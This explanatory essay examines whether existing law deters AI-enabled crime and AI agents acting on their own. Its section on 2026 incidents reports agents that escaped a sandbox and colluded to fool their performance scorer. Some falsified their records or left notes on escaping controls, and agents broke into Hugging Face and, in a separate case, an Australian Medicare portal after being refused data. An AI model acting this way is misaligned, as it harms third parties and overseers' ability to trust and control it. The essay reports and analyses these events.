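Prosecutors have reasons to indict people they don't expect to catch. An indictment can confine a hacker to his own country for life because he risks arrest abroad, though some hackers travel anyway. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at an airport in Milan at the request of the United States, which accused him of hacking for Chinese state security. An indictment can also lead to the arrest of people whom state officers hire. Karim Baratov, a Canadian whom Russian intelligence officers had paid to break into email accounts, was sentenced to five years in an American prison, but the two officers charged with him never came to court.

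The German police also name suspects to ruin their standing among other criminals, and combine this with seizing money and shutting down servers, according to heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation*. Police from several countries did the same to LockBit in February 2024, and ransom payments to the group fell by 79 per cent in the following months. But LockBit was still the fourth most common ransomware in Germany in 2025, and the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, found that other gangs had largely replaced those that collapsed. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) reacted to police action in July 2025 with a record wave of attacks on German targets, though the attacks did little damage.

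Treaties could raise *r*, but mostly among countries that already cooperate. More than 80 countries have joined the Budapest Convention, which helps police obtain evidence across borders, but Russia and China have not. By mid-2026, a newer United Nations convention had 74 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needed to take effect.

### What states can do to each other

A government can't imprison another government, but it can respond to an attack with penalties such as sanctions. The most encouraging case followed the 2014 indictment of the Chinese officers. Washington threatened sanctions, and in September 2015 Xi Jinping promised Barack Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking to benefit its companies. The security firm FireEye saw far fewer Chinese intrusions. However, the decline had begun about a year before the promise, some of the hackers may have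 become harder to detect, and American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

Sanctions work best on a country with a lot of trade to lose. North Korea has very little, and it already evades sanctions partly by hacking. Its hackers stole 1.5 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and TechTarget cites a United Nations estimate that such thefts pay for roughly 40 per cent of the country's weapons programme. Further sanctions, like longer prison sentences, would therefore do little to deter it. In March 2026 the White House ordered the State Department to pressure countries that shelter cybercriminals, but it is too early to judge the results.

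For the worst attacks, the main deterrent is the fear of military retaliation. In 2024 US agencies warned that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had gained access to the networks of American energy, water and transport companies so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. The threat of retaliation did not stop this preparation. The group has not disrupted the networks, which may be because China fears the response or because it never planned to use the access except in a war.

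The threat of retaliation deters biological attacks less well than nuclear ones because it depends on identifying the attacker quickly and correctly. A nuclear missile has a visible launch site, whereas a disease can spread for weeks before anyone notices it. In October 2001 ABC News reported, wrongly, that the anthrax in letters mailed that autumn contained an additive linked to Iraq. A president who had retaliated on that basis would have attacked the wrong country. It may not even be clear that there was an attack. US intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory accident or from animals, though they agree that nobody developed it as a weapon.

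The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American secrets. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China and the United States can each veto any action.

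The convention has probably still done some good, because very few governments now want to be seen with biological weapons. A contagious weapon could also kill the attacker's own population. Both are decent reasons to think most states won't start a pandemic on purpose, but they apply much less to a small group operating from a state's territory without its knowledge.

### Laws that stop at the border

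Defenders of the existing-law argument can reply that an American law on AI developers wouldn't reach a Chinese intelligence officer any better than American criminal law does. It wouldn't bind his government, which can train its own models, or foreign companies that publish open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released capable models this way, and nobody can recall them. A strict American law might even push both attackers and honest customers towards products with fewer safeguards.

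This is a strong objection to the claim that developer duties would stop all catastrophic misuse. A U.S. state law on developers is especially limited, although it can cover out-of-state companies that do business in the state. Reaching foreign developers would require agreements with other governments, above all China's.

The objection applies to punishment, which requires identifying and arresting the attacker, but a model can refuse a request, or a company can close an account, without either. Anthropic shut out GTG-1002's operators even though no American court could have reached them. If Anthropic identified them correctly, they had chosen an American model when Chinese ones were available, presumably because it did the job better. A law on AI companies can therefore reach foreign attackers who rely on those companies' models.

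How much this is worth depends on three quantities. Let *s* be the share of dangerous attackers who rely on such models, *b* the share of those whom the safeguards block, and *w* the share of blocked attackers who find a good enough substitute. The safeguards then prevent a fraction

*s* × *b* × (1 − *w*)

of the attacks. If 60 per cent of attackers rely on these models, safeguards block half of them, and 70 per cent of the blocked ones find a substitute, the result is 9 per cent. Nobody knows the real values. The figure would also overstate what a law achieves, because some companies would have safeguards without one, as Anthropic did.

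The most important of the three is probably *w*. If open-weight models were as good as the best company-run ones, almost every blocked attacker could switch to them, and the safeguards would prevent very little. If open-weight models are a year behind, an attacker who needs the most capable model has to wait, and defenders have that year to fix weak software or stockpile vaccines. Even safeguards with a modest effect could do more than criminal law can against protected attackers, such as the foreign hacker with a 0.8 per cent risk of punishment.

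## Harm done by AI systems that nobody told to commit a crime

In 2026 several companies admitted that their AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves, had broken into strangers' computers when nobody had asked them to. Computer intrusion laws apply to people and companies, not software, and the people responsible for the agents may not have committed a crime. When a hacker works for a hostile government, prosecutors may be unable to arrest him, but they can at least indict him by name because he chose to break in.

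### Why there may be no guilty person

Prosecutors normally look for the prohibited act and the required mental state (mens rea) in the same person. A burglar, for example, climbs through the window and knows that the house isn't his. When an AI agent breaks into a computer, the software performs the act, and the engineers who started it may not know about the break-in when it happens. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, calls the result an "accountability gap", in which there are victims and damage but no obvious person to punish.

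Most federal criminal statutes apply to "whoever" commits the forbidden act, a word the U.S. Code defines to include individuals and organisations such as companies, but not software. Congress could change the definition, but convicting an AI agent would achieve little. The agent owns nothing that a court could take as a fine. A judge could order the company to delete it, but the company might have thousands of copies and a nearly identical successor in training. In Becker's model of deterrence, the punishment *f* would be zero. Training a model to avoid certain actions may work, but then the developer is preventing the harm rather than the criminal court.

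Criminal law leaves a gap only when no human intended the crime. Under section 2 of Title 18, anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself is as guilty as if he had. Someone who tells an agent to break into a hospital's network is therefore guilty of the break-in, just as a poisoner is guilty when a waiter unknowingly serves the poisoned drink.

Federal courts hold a company criminally responsible when an employee commits a crime as part of her job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If an AI agent does the same thing, the prosecutor has to persuade a court that software counts as an employee. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, says a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. Even if a court disagreed, the company's guilt would depend on the employee's guilty mind, which software may not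 have.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident began as a test of hacking skills. In July, OpenAI was running models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises an independent assessment published on 26 August by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had been working together on ways to fool the system that scored their performance, and the attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how that system worked.

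Hugging Face gave a slightly different account, saying that the intruders were trying to get the test answers and had accessed five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper report. By either account, nobody at OpenAI stood to gain from the break-in.

If the 700 agents had been people, prosecutors would have had excellent evidence of a guilty mind. Some agents falsified records of what they had done, though METR described the falsification it found as small-scale. One left itself notes on how to escape its controls. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) lists those notes among the records that state officials told OpenAI to keep. Juries often infer guilt from this sort of concealment, but this evidence is about software and doesn't show that any employee knew what the agents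 were doing.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that one model had published a harmful program, which ran on 15 systems (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Meta later reported a breach of its own.

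People running security tests normally tell a model to attack practice targets, so in a sense they had asked for hacking, though not of those organisations. Similarly, a human security tester who is hired to attack one company and mistakenly attacks another has probably not committed the federal offence of unauthorised access, because he thought he had permission.

In the third case, in June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation that did not test hacking. When a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, refused some of its requests, the agent hacked into the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence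 that it had reached patient records. Ministers called the impact relatively minor, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of agent runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days later.

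### How governments responded

Australia came closest to treating its incident as a crime. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said it "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). Prime Minister Albanese announced that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI (Associated Press, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, September 2026).

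In early November the Australian Federal Police said that it had received no formal report of a crime, had not begun a criminal investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The victim was the government, which evidently hadn't made a report. When journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

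The wording of the Australian offence may explain this. Under the Criminal Code, a person who gains unauthorised access to restricted data is guilty only if he intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Australia's rules on corporate guilt are broader than America's, since a prosecutor can rely on a company culture that tolerated the offence. But an employee, agent or officer still has to commit the physical act, so the question remains whether software can be any of those.

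On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from its review, including one to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty if a model it was responsible for developing did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for bribery abroad, which makes a company liable for its associates' bribes unless it had adequate procedures to stop them. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". He evidently thinks current law allows that argument. The first version of SB 1047 reflected a similar worry, since it covered damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human.

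The Australian government intends to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, and nobody has yet published the text of a new offence. The government also plans to require companies to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome such a rule and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

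In early August, a coalition of 15 US states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour, and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent his own list of questions (Reuters, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*). Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless outsiders supervised it.

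California went further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and said that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models don't carry out cyberattacks, even during testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. On 16 November he sued the company. The civil suit claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. No court has ruled on either claim, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

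By early December 2026, no prosecutor in either country appears to have charged anyone over these incidents, and no official appears to have said outright that a person or company committed a crime. This is weaker evidence of a gap in the law than it seems, because the known damage was small and prosecutors often decline small cases even when the law is clear. They might try much harder to bring charges if an agent shut down a hospital.

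The California suit is good evidence for the argument that existing laws already cover this kind of harm. Both claims rest on laws much older than modern AI, and neither requires the state to prove that OpenAI wanted its agents to hack anyone. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to order the company to change its practices, so the suit could prevent later harm.

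The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant. If it instead counted every Californian misled by a safety claim, a million of them would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. If Bonta wins an injunction, a judge will in effect be writing safety rules for one developer after an accident, which is a slow and uneven way to get them.

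### Recklessness, negligence and wilful blindness

Criminal law doesn't always require intent. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if he should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't. In both cases his conduct must also fall far below what a reasonable person would do. A driver who sees a red light and speeds through it is reckless, while one who misses the light because he is reading a text message may be negligent.

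Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He may not need to establish which in a civil case, but the difference could be decisive in a criminal one, because ignoring a warning can be reckless and missing one is at most negligent. Hawley thinks OpenAI knew and carried on. METR's assessment doesn't settle this, because it covered mainly the week from 7 to 13 July and did not establish when the company learned what the agents were doing.

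The prosecutor also needs an offence that requires recklessness rather than intent. Section 1030 doesn't fit a company that was careless about what its agents might do, because it punishes recklessness only after an intentional break-in. If the agents shut down a hospital and patients died, state manslaughter law could apply, because it doesn't require an intentional break-in. But if they destroyed the records of every bank in the country without killing anybody, a serious federal charge would be hard to find.

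Convicting a manufacturer is difficult even when people have died and a suitable offence exists. In 1978 three young women died in Indiana when the fuel tank of their Ford Pinto caught fire after a collision. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that its executives knew the tank was dangerous and left it unfixed to save money. The facts were about as favourable as a prosecutor could expect, because the defect was known and Ford had worked out what it would cost to fix. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. A conviction would have brought a fine of at most 30,000 dollars.

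A California case had the opposite outcome. Marjorie Knoller kept two very large dogs in her San Francisco flat. People had told her repeatedly that the dogs were dangerous, and there had been about 30 incidents in which they got out of control or threatened people and other dogs. She admitted she wasn't strong enough to hold them, but still took them through the building without muzzles. In 2001 they killed a neighbour, Diane Whipple, in the hallway.

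A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder, and the courts then spent years deciding what she had to have known to be guilty of it. The trial judge thought murder required her to have known of a high probability that someone would die, and ordered a new trial on that charge. The appeal court thought it enough that she had consciously disregarded a risk of serious injury. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the California Supreme Court took a position between these, requiring her to have been aware that she was endangering another person's life. The trial court later reinstated the conviction, and she received 15 years to life.

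Dogs are a fair comparison for AI agents in that nobody had to decide whether Knoller's dogs had a guilty mind. The authorities destroyed them, and prosecutors charged the person who knew what they were like. The comparison works less well for the warnings. People told Knoller that her dogs might attack someone, and they did. A developer may have seen agents cheat on tests and talk to each other without permission, and still not have expected them to break into another company. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), and points out that OpenAI had itself warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A general warning about an industry is weaker evidence than 30 incidents with the same two dogs, but OpenAI now has its own record of incidents, and a company that has a similar accident in 2027 will find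 it much harder to claim that it was surprised.

In the case closest to AI, prosecutors charged the most junior person involved. In March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators later found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture. The local prosecutor nevertheless found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors charged her, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

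Vasquez had neglected a specific duty, so charging her was reasonable. But the designers' mistakes also contributed to the death, and many people made them, perhaps none of whom was reckless individually. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator in such cases a "moral crumple zone", because the operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. When hundreds of AI agents run overnight, there may be no human operator to charge.

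Low probabilities are another difficulty, because catastrophic misuse or accidents may be very unlikely in any single test. Suppose a test has a one in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths, but a jury might not consider such a small chance a "substantial" risk. But drunk drivers who kill someone do go to prison for manslaughter, even though a typical drunk trip has only roughly a one in 10,000 chance of ending in a death. In surveys, Americans admit to well over 100 million episodes of drunk driving a year, and crashes involving drunk drivers kill somewhat more than 10,000 people. A developer has a better excuse than a drunk driver, because companies run many dangerous tests to make models safer, and jurors might well find the risk justifiable.

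Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, the Supreme Court held in 2011, a defendant counts as knowing a fact if he believed there was a high probability that it was true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A laboratory director who suspected that her AI agents were attacking strangers and switched off the monitoring to avoid finding out could meet this test, but a director who never bought good monitoring would not meet it for that reason alone.

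OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach because it went looking, and everything it found is now potential evidence against it. This gives companies an incentive to look less hard, because they would have fewer incidents to explain. To reduce this incentive, the Australian review asks the government to explore legal protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Criminal law can't easily solve this problem by itself, since prosecutions depend on such evidence.

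Congress has occasionally made negligence a crime in dangerous industries. An old federal statute makes it a crime for those running a ship to cause a death through negligence, and the Clean Water Act punishes negligent pollution. BP pleaded guilty to offences under both after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers, and it agreed to pay 4 billion dollars in penalties. Prosecutors later dropped manslaughter charges against two supervisors on the rig. No equivalent federal offence exists for AI developers. Congress could create one, but it would be the kind of technology-specific law that proponents of the strong version of the existing-law argument say is unnecessary.

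### Proposals from legal scholars

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, proposes the smallest departure from current law. Ayres and Balkin observe that people could use AI to avoid liability if liability depends on intention, because AI systems have no intentions in the human sense. They would have courts judge the system's behaviour by objective standards, either by asking whether it behaved with reasonable care or by presuming that it intended the foreseeable results of its actions. Courts would hold the people and organisations that designed or used the system responsible.

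Under this approach the Medicare case is easy. A reasonable researcher who had been refused data would have stopped or asked for permission, so the agent's conduct fell short and OpenAI would be responsible, whatever its staff knew. Courts already apply objective standards in negligence and product liability cases, so the proposal is partly a defence of existing law. The proposal works better for damages than for prison sentences, because most people think imprisonment requires personal fault. Ayres and Balkin also concede that rules based on intention, which include most of the weapons and computer crimes, don't work well for AI.

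*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law and refuse illegal actions even when their users order them, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. It proposes that the law treat agents as having duties without giving them rights. Earlier scholars had assumed that programmers would need to translate statutes into code, but the paper points out that current models can read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language.

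This proposal depends on existing criminal law more than any other, because it applies the rules that already bind humans to AI agents. But those rules would prevent crimes by agents only if somebody built the agents to follow them. A competitor might prefer an agent that gets the job done even if it breaks the law, so the law would have to require compliance. O'Keefe and his co-authors discuss an ex ante rule, under which developers or government users would have to show in advance that an agent complies. Compliance would be hard to check. The July agents belonged to a company that was trying to contain them, and some of them altered their own records, so a good score on a test of obedience might be weak evidence that an agent will follow the law.

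In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein consider a more distant possibility, a capable AI system whose own goals conflict with ours. The law now treats such a system as property that its owner may switch off or retrain at any time. Threatening it with punishment therefore adds no deterrence, because it already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and the AI system are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. They propose giving AI systems basic private rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that both sides can gain from trade and have something to lose by fighting.

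Invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that peaceful trade is worth 3 a year to each side and open conflict is worth 1, while a side that attacks by surprise gets 5 in the year of the attack and 1 in each year after it. If there is only one year, attacking pays better. If the relationship has a probability *w* of continuing from each year to the next, peace is worth more when

3 / (1 − *w*) > 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*),

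which is true whenever *w* is above one half. But this assumes that the victim survives and can retaliate. If the attacker collects 5 every year because nobody is left to resist, attacking pays better for any value of *w*. The proposal is therefore weakest against the AI systems that would be most dangerous.

Salib and Goldstein's argument also assumes that an AI system cares about keeping what it owns. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently pursuing a better test score, so owning money would have given them no reason to stop. Salib and Goldstein would reply that they are writing about more capable systems with lasting goals, which their argument may suit better. Like people who argue that existing law already covers AI misuse, they think extra punishment for AI systems is pointless, but their reason is that current law gives such systems no motive to obey it.

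## Whether the law reaches the company that built the model

A person who uses an AI model to plan a massacre has criminal intent. The argument that existing law is enough usually covers only that person's crime. But if existing law already held developers liable for that kind of help, a new duty on them might well be redundant. To hold a developer liable, prosecutors would have to show that it was the user's accomplice, or victims would have to persuade a civil court that it owes them damages.

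### What makes a helper guilty

Secondary liability is responsibility for helping with someone else's crime or conspiring in it. Under federal law, a person aids and abets a crime only if he does something to further it and wants it to succeed, and a conspirator must intend that someone carry it out. According to Just Security's guide, knowledge of the crime is generally not enough. A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a man he takes for a burglar is probably not an accomplice unless he wanted the burglary to happen.

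Some statutes require less, such as section 2339A on material support, under which knowledge is enough even if the helper hopes the plan fails. A manager at an AI company who learned that a particular customer was making nerve gas, and kept the account open, could be guilty of material support. But he would have to know about that plot, not just that a few of the company's millions of users are probably dangerous.

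The prosecutions of Backpage and FedEx show how much criminal liability depends on the defendant's purpose. Backpage.com was a classified advertising site with many ads for prostitution. In 2018 the Justice Department seized it and indicted seven people who had created or run it. According to the indictment, they had edited ads to remove explicit offers of sex for money, coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators, and capped the number of alerts the site sent to a national centre for missing and exploited children. Two executives pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others in 2023.

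FedEx had shipped drugs for online pharmacies that sold them to anyone who filled in a questionnaire. Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014, alleging that federal agencies and Congress had warned it several times, and that it kept shipping after learning some pharmacy owners had been arrested. UPS had paid 40 million dollars to settle similar allegations. FedEx went to trial, and the government dropped the case four days in without saying why. The judge had just asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who dealt regularly with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies.

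Just Security attributes the different outcomes to how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had built its business around them. Like FedEx, the developer of a general-purpose model mainly serves lawful customers and has not built its business around criminals. Its help is closer to Backpage's in detail, because a chatbot fits its answer to the person asking. But Backpage's staff edited ads, whereas nobody at an AI company chooses the words a chatbot sends to a particular user. A seller who trained a model for hacking and advertised it to criminals would be much easier to convict.

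The Justice Department has shown little interest in going further. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime." He was speaking to the cryptocurrency industry, but he added that the law is the same for every technology. A speech doesn't bind later prosecutors.

### Twitter and the gunmakers

The Supreme Court has also made it hard to win a civil suit that treats a company as an accomplice. In 2017 a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that lets American victims claim damages from anyone who aids and abets international terrorism. The family said the companies had known for years that Islamic State was recruiting and raising money on their platforms. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023,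 Justia), the Court accepted this for the sake of argument but still ruled unanimously for the companies. They had treated the group much like any other user, and nobody alleged that the gunman had used their sites to plan the attack. The family was essentially complaining that the companies had failed to remove accounts, and the Court knew of no duty to cut off customers who misuse a communication service. It reasoned that such a duty could make any communications provider liable for almost any wrongdoing by its users.

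Two years later the Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit accusing seven American gunmakers of aiding dealers who sold to drug traffickers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Kagan had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But she wrote that a merchant who knows some customers will misuse his goods is not an accomplice unless he takes steps to promote the crime. Mexico hadn't named the dealers, and the gunmakers sold through independent wholesalers. The gunmakers could have done more to find the bad dealers and cut them off, but failing to do so didn't make them accomplices.

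Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales v. United States*, a 1943 case about a mail-order pharmacy. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year, but Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders, although federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. The Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy.

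An AI developer is in a somewhat worse position than Twitter was, because Twitter passed on other people's messages and a chatbot composes its own. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in the Twitter case, in a passage Courthouse News quotes, that courts may infer culpable help more easily when there is a "direct nexus" between the defendant's acts and the wrong. If a terrorist followed a model's instructions step by step, the connection would be very direct. But a court would still look for someone at the company who consciously took part. The developer would have to notice a customer whose requests had as little innocent explanation as the doctor's morphine orders, and then encourage him.

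Kagan also wrote that a failure to act rarely makes anyone an accomplice without an independent duty to act. So the reach of existing law depends partly on whether legislators create new duties. If a statute required developers to block weapons requests, a company that ignored it would look a little more like an accomplice, although the Court said in the Twitter case that even a duty to remove accounts wouldn't have been enough on those facts.

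### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has tried to apply accomplice law to a chatbot. In April 2026 he opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, in which two people died and several others were wounded. Before the shooting, the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention, according to chat logs described in WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). Police say he also asked for and got advice on weapons and ammunition.

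Florida treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as equally guilty of it. Uthmeier claims in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". This is doubtful, because a person who answered Ikner's questions would normally be an accomplice only if he meant to help with a shooting. A librarian who told Ikner when the student union was busy would not be one. The state would still need to find someone at OpenAI who had a guilty mind. That is presumably why it subpoenaed the company's training materials on threats, its policies on reporting crimes, and charts of who ran it on three dates, including the day of the shooting. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it bore no responsibility, and it has also said that ChatGPT answered questions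 and did not encourage him.

In September Uthmeier proposed a new criminal law covering any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension from doing business in the state. Nobody had drafted the bill at that point, and the legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027. Uthmeier has pushed criminal law further against an AI developer than any other American prosecutor, and he evidently thinks existing law is not enough. As of early December 2026, he does not appear to have charged OpenAI.

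### Suing over someone else's crime

Victims have a better chance in tort, the part of civil law that lets injured people claim damages. In a negligence case they don't need to show that the developer wanted anyone hurt, only that it owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused their injury. Congress gave gunmakers immunity from most such suits in 2005, which is why Mexico had to argue that they were accomplices. AI developers have no such immunity. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it probably doesn't cover text written by a company's own model.

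A crime by someone else traditionally breaks the chain of causation between carelessness and injury. But courts make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. If a landlord won't mend the front door after a string of burglaries and a burglar then attacks a tenant, the landlord can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar.

Judges have let victims of terrorism sue organisations for failing to guard against a foreseeable attack. In 2003 a federal judge refused to dismiss suits by families of the September 11 victims against the airlines and Boeing, which had designed the cockpit doors. He reasoned that they could have foreseen hijackers crashing an aircraft. In 2005 a New York jury found the Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center, 68 per cent at fault for the 1993 bombing there and the bombers 32 per cent, because the authority had ignored warnings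 about its underground car park. New York's highest court threw the case out in 2011 because the authority, as a public body, had immunity for that sort of decision, which a private AI company would not have.

A developer that has published test results on whether its model can help make a biological weapon will struggle to claim that it never foresaw that use. But foreseeing a harm doesn't settle whether the developer had a legal duty to prevent it. New York's highest court held in 2001 that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because the pool of possible plaintiffs was so large. The pool would be much larger after an engineered pandemic.

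Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (RAND, 2024) that tort law already creates a significant legal risk for developers who take inadequate precautions, and that falling short of the industry's best safety practices may add substantially to that risk. They also found considerable uncertainty about liability for misuse by third parties, and expected states to treat it differently. Their report supports both sides of the debate, because the threat of a lawsuit is real but developers can't work out how large it is.

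Survivors of the Florida State shooting and victims' families are now testing these rules in federal court, where they have sued OpenAI. OpenAI argued in September that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A ruling on these motions would be one of the first on whether a developer owes a duty to people its user attacks.

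### Whether a chatbot is a product

Plaintiffs also rely on product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Courts disagree about which category software belongs in. The National Law Review compares two 2023 rulings on social media. In one, a California state judge thought Facebook was more like a service. In the other, a federal judge declined to label whole platforms and asked whether each disputed feature was a product.

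The most useful ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims against Character Technologies go ahead. The company's app lets people talk to invented characters, and the mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the decision, and other judges don't have to follow it.

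The same month, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by a radio host over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI won partly because the host had not shown that it fell below any recognised standard of care. Other plaintiffs will have the same problem while the industry has few agreed standards.

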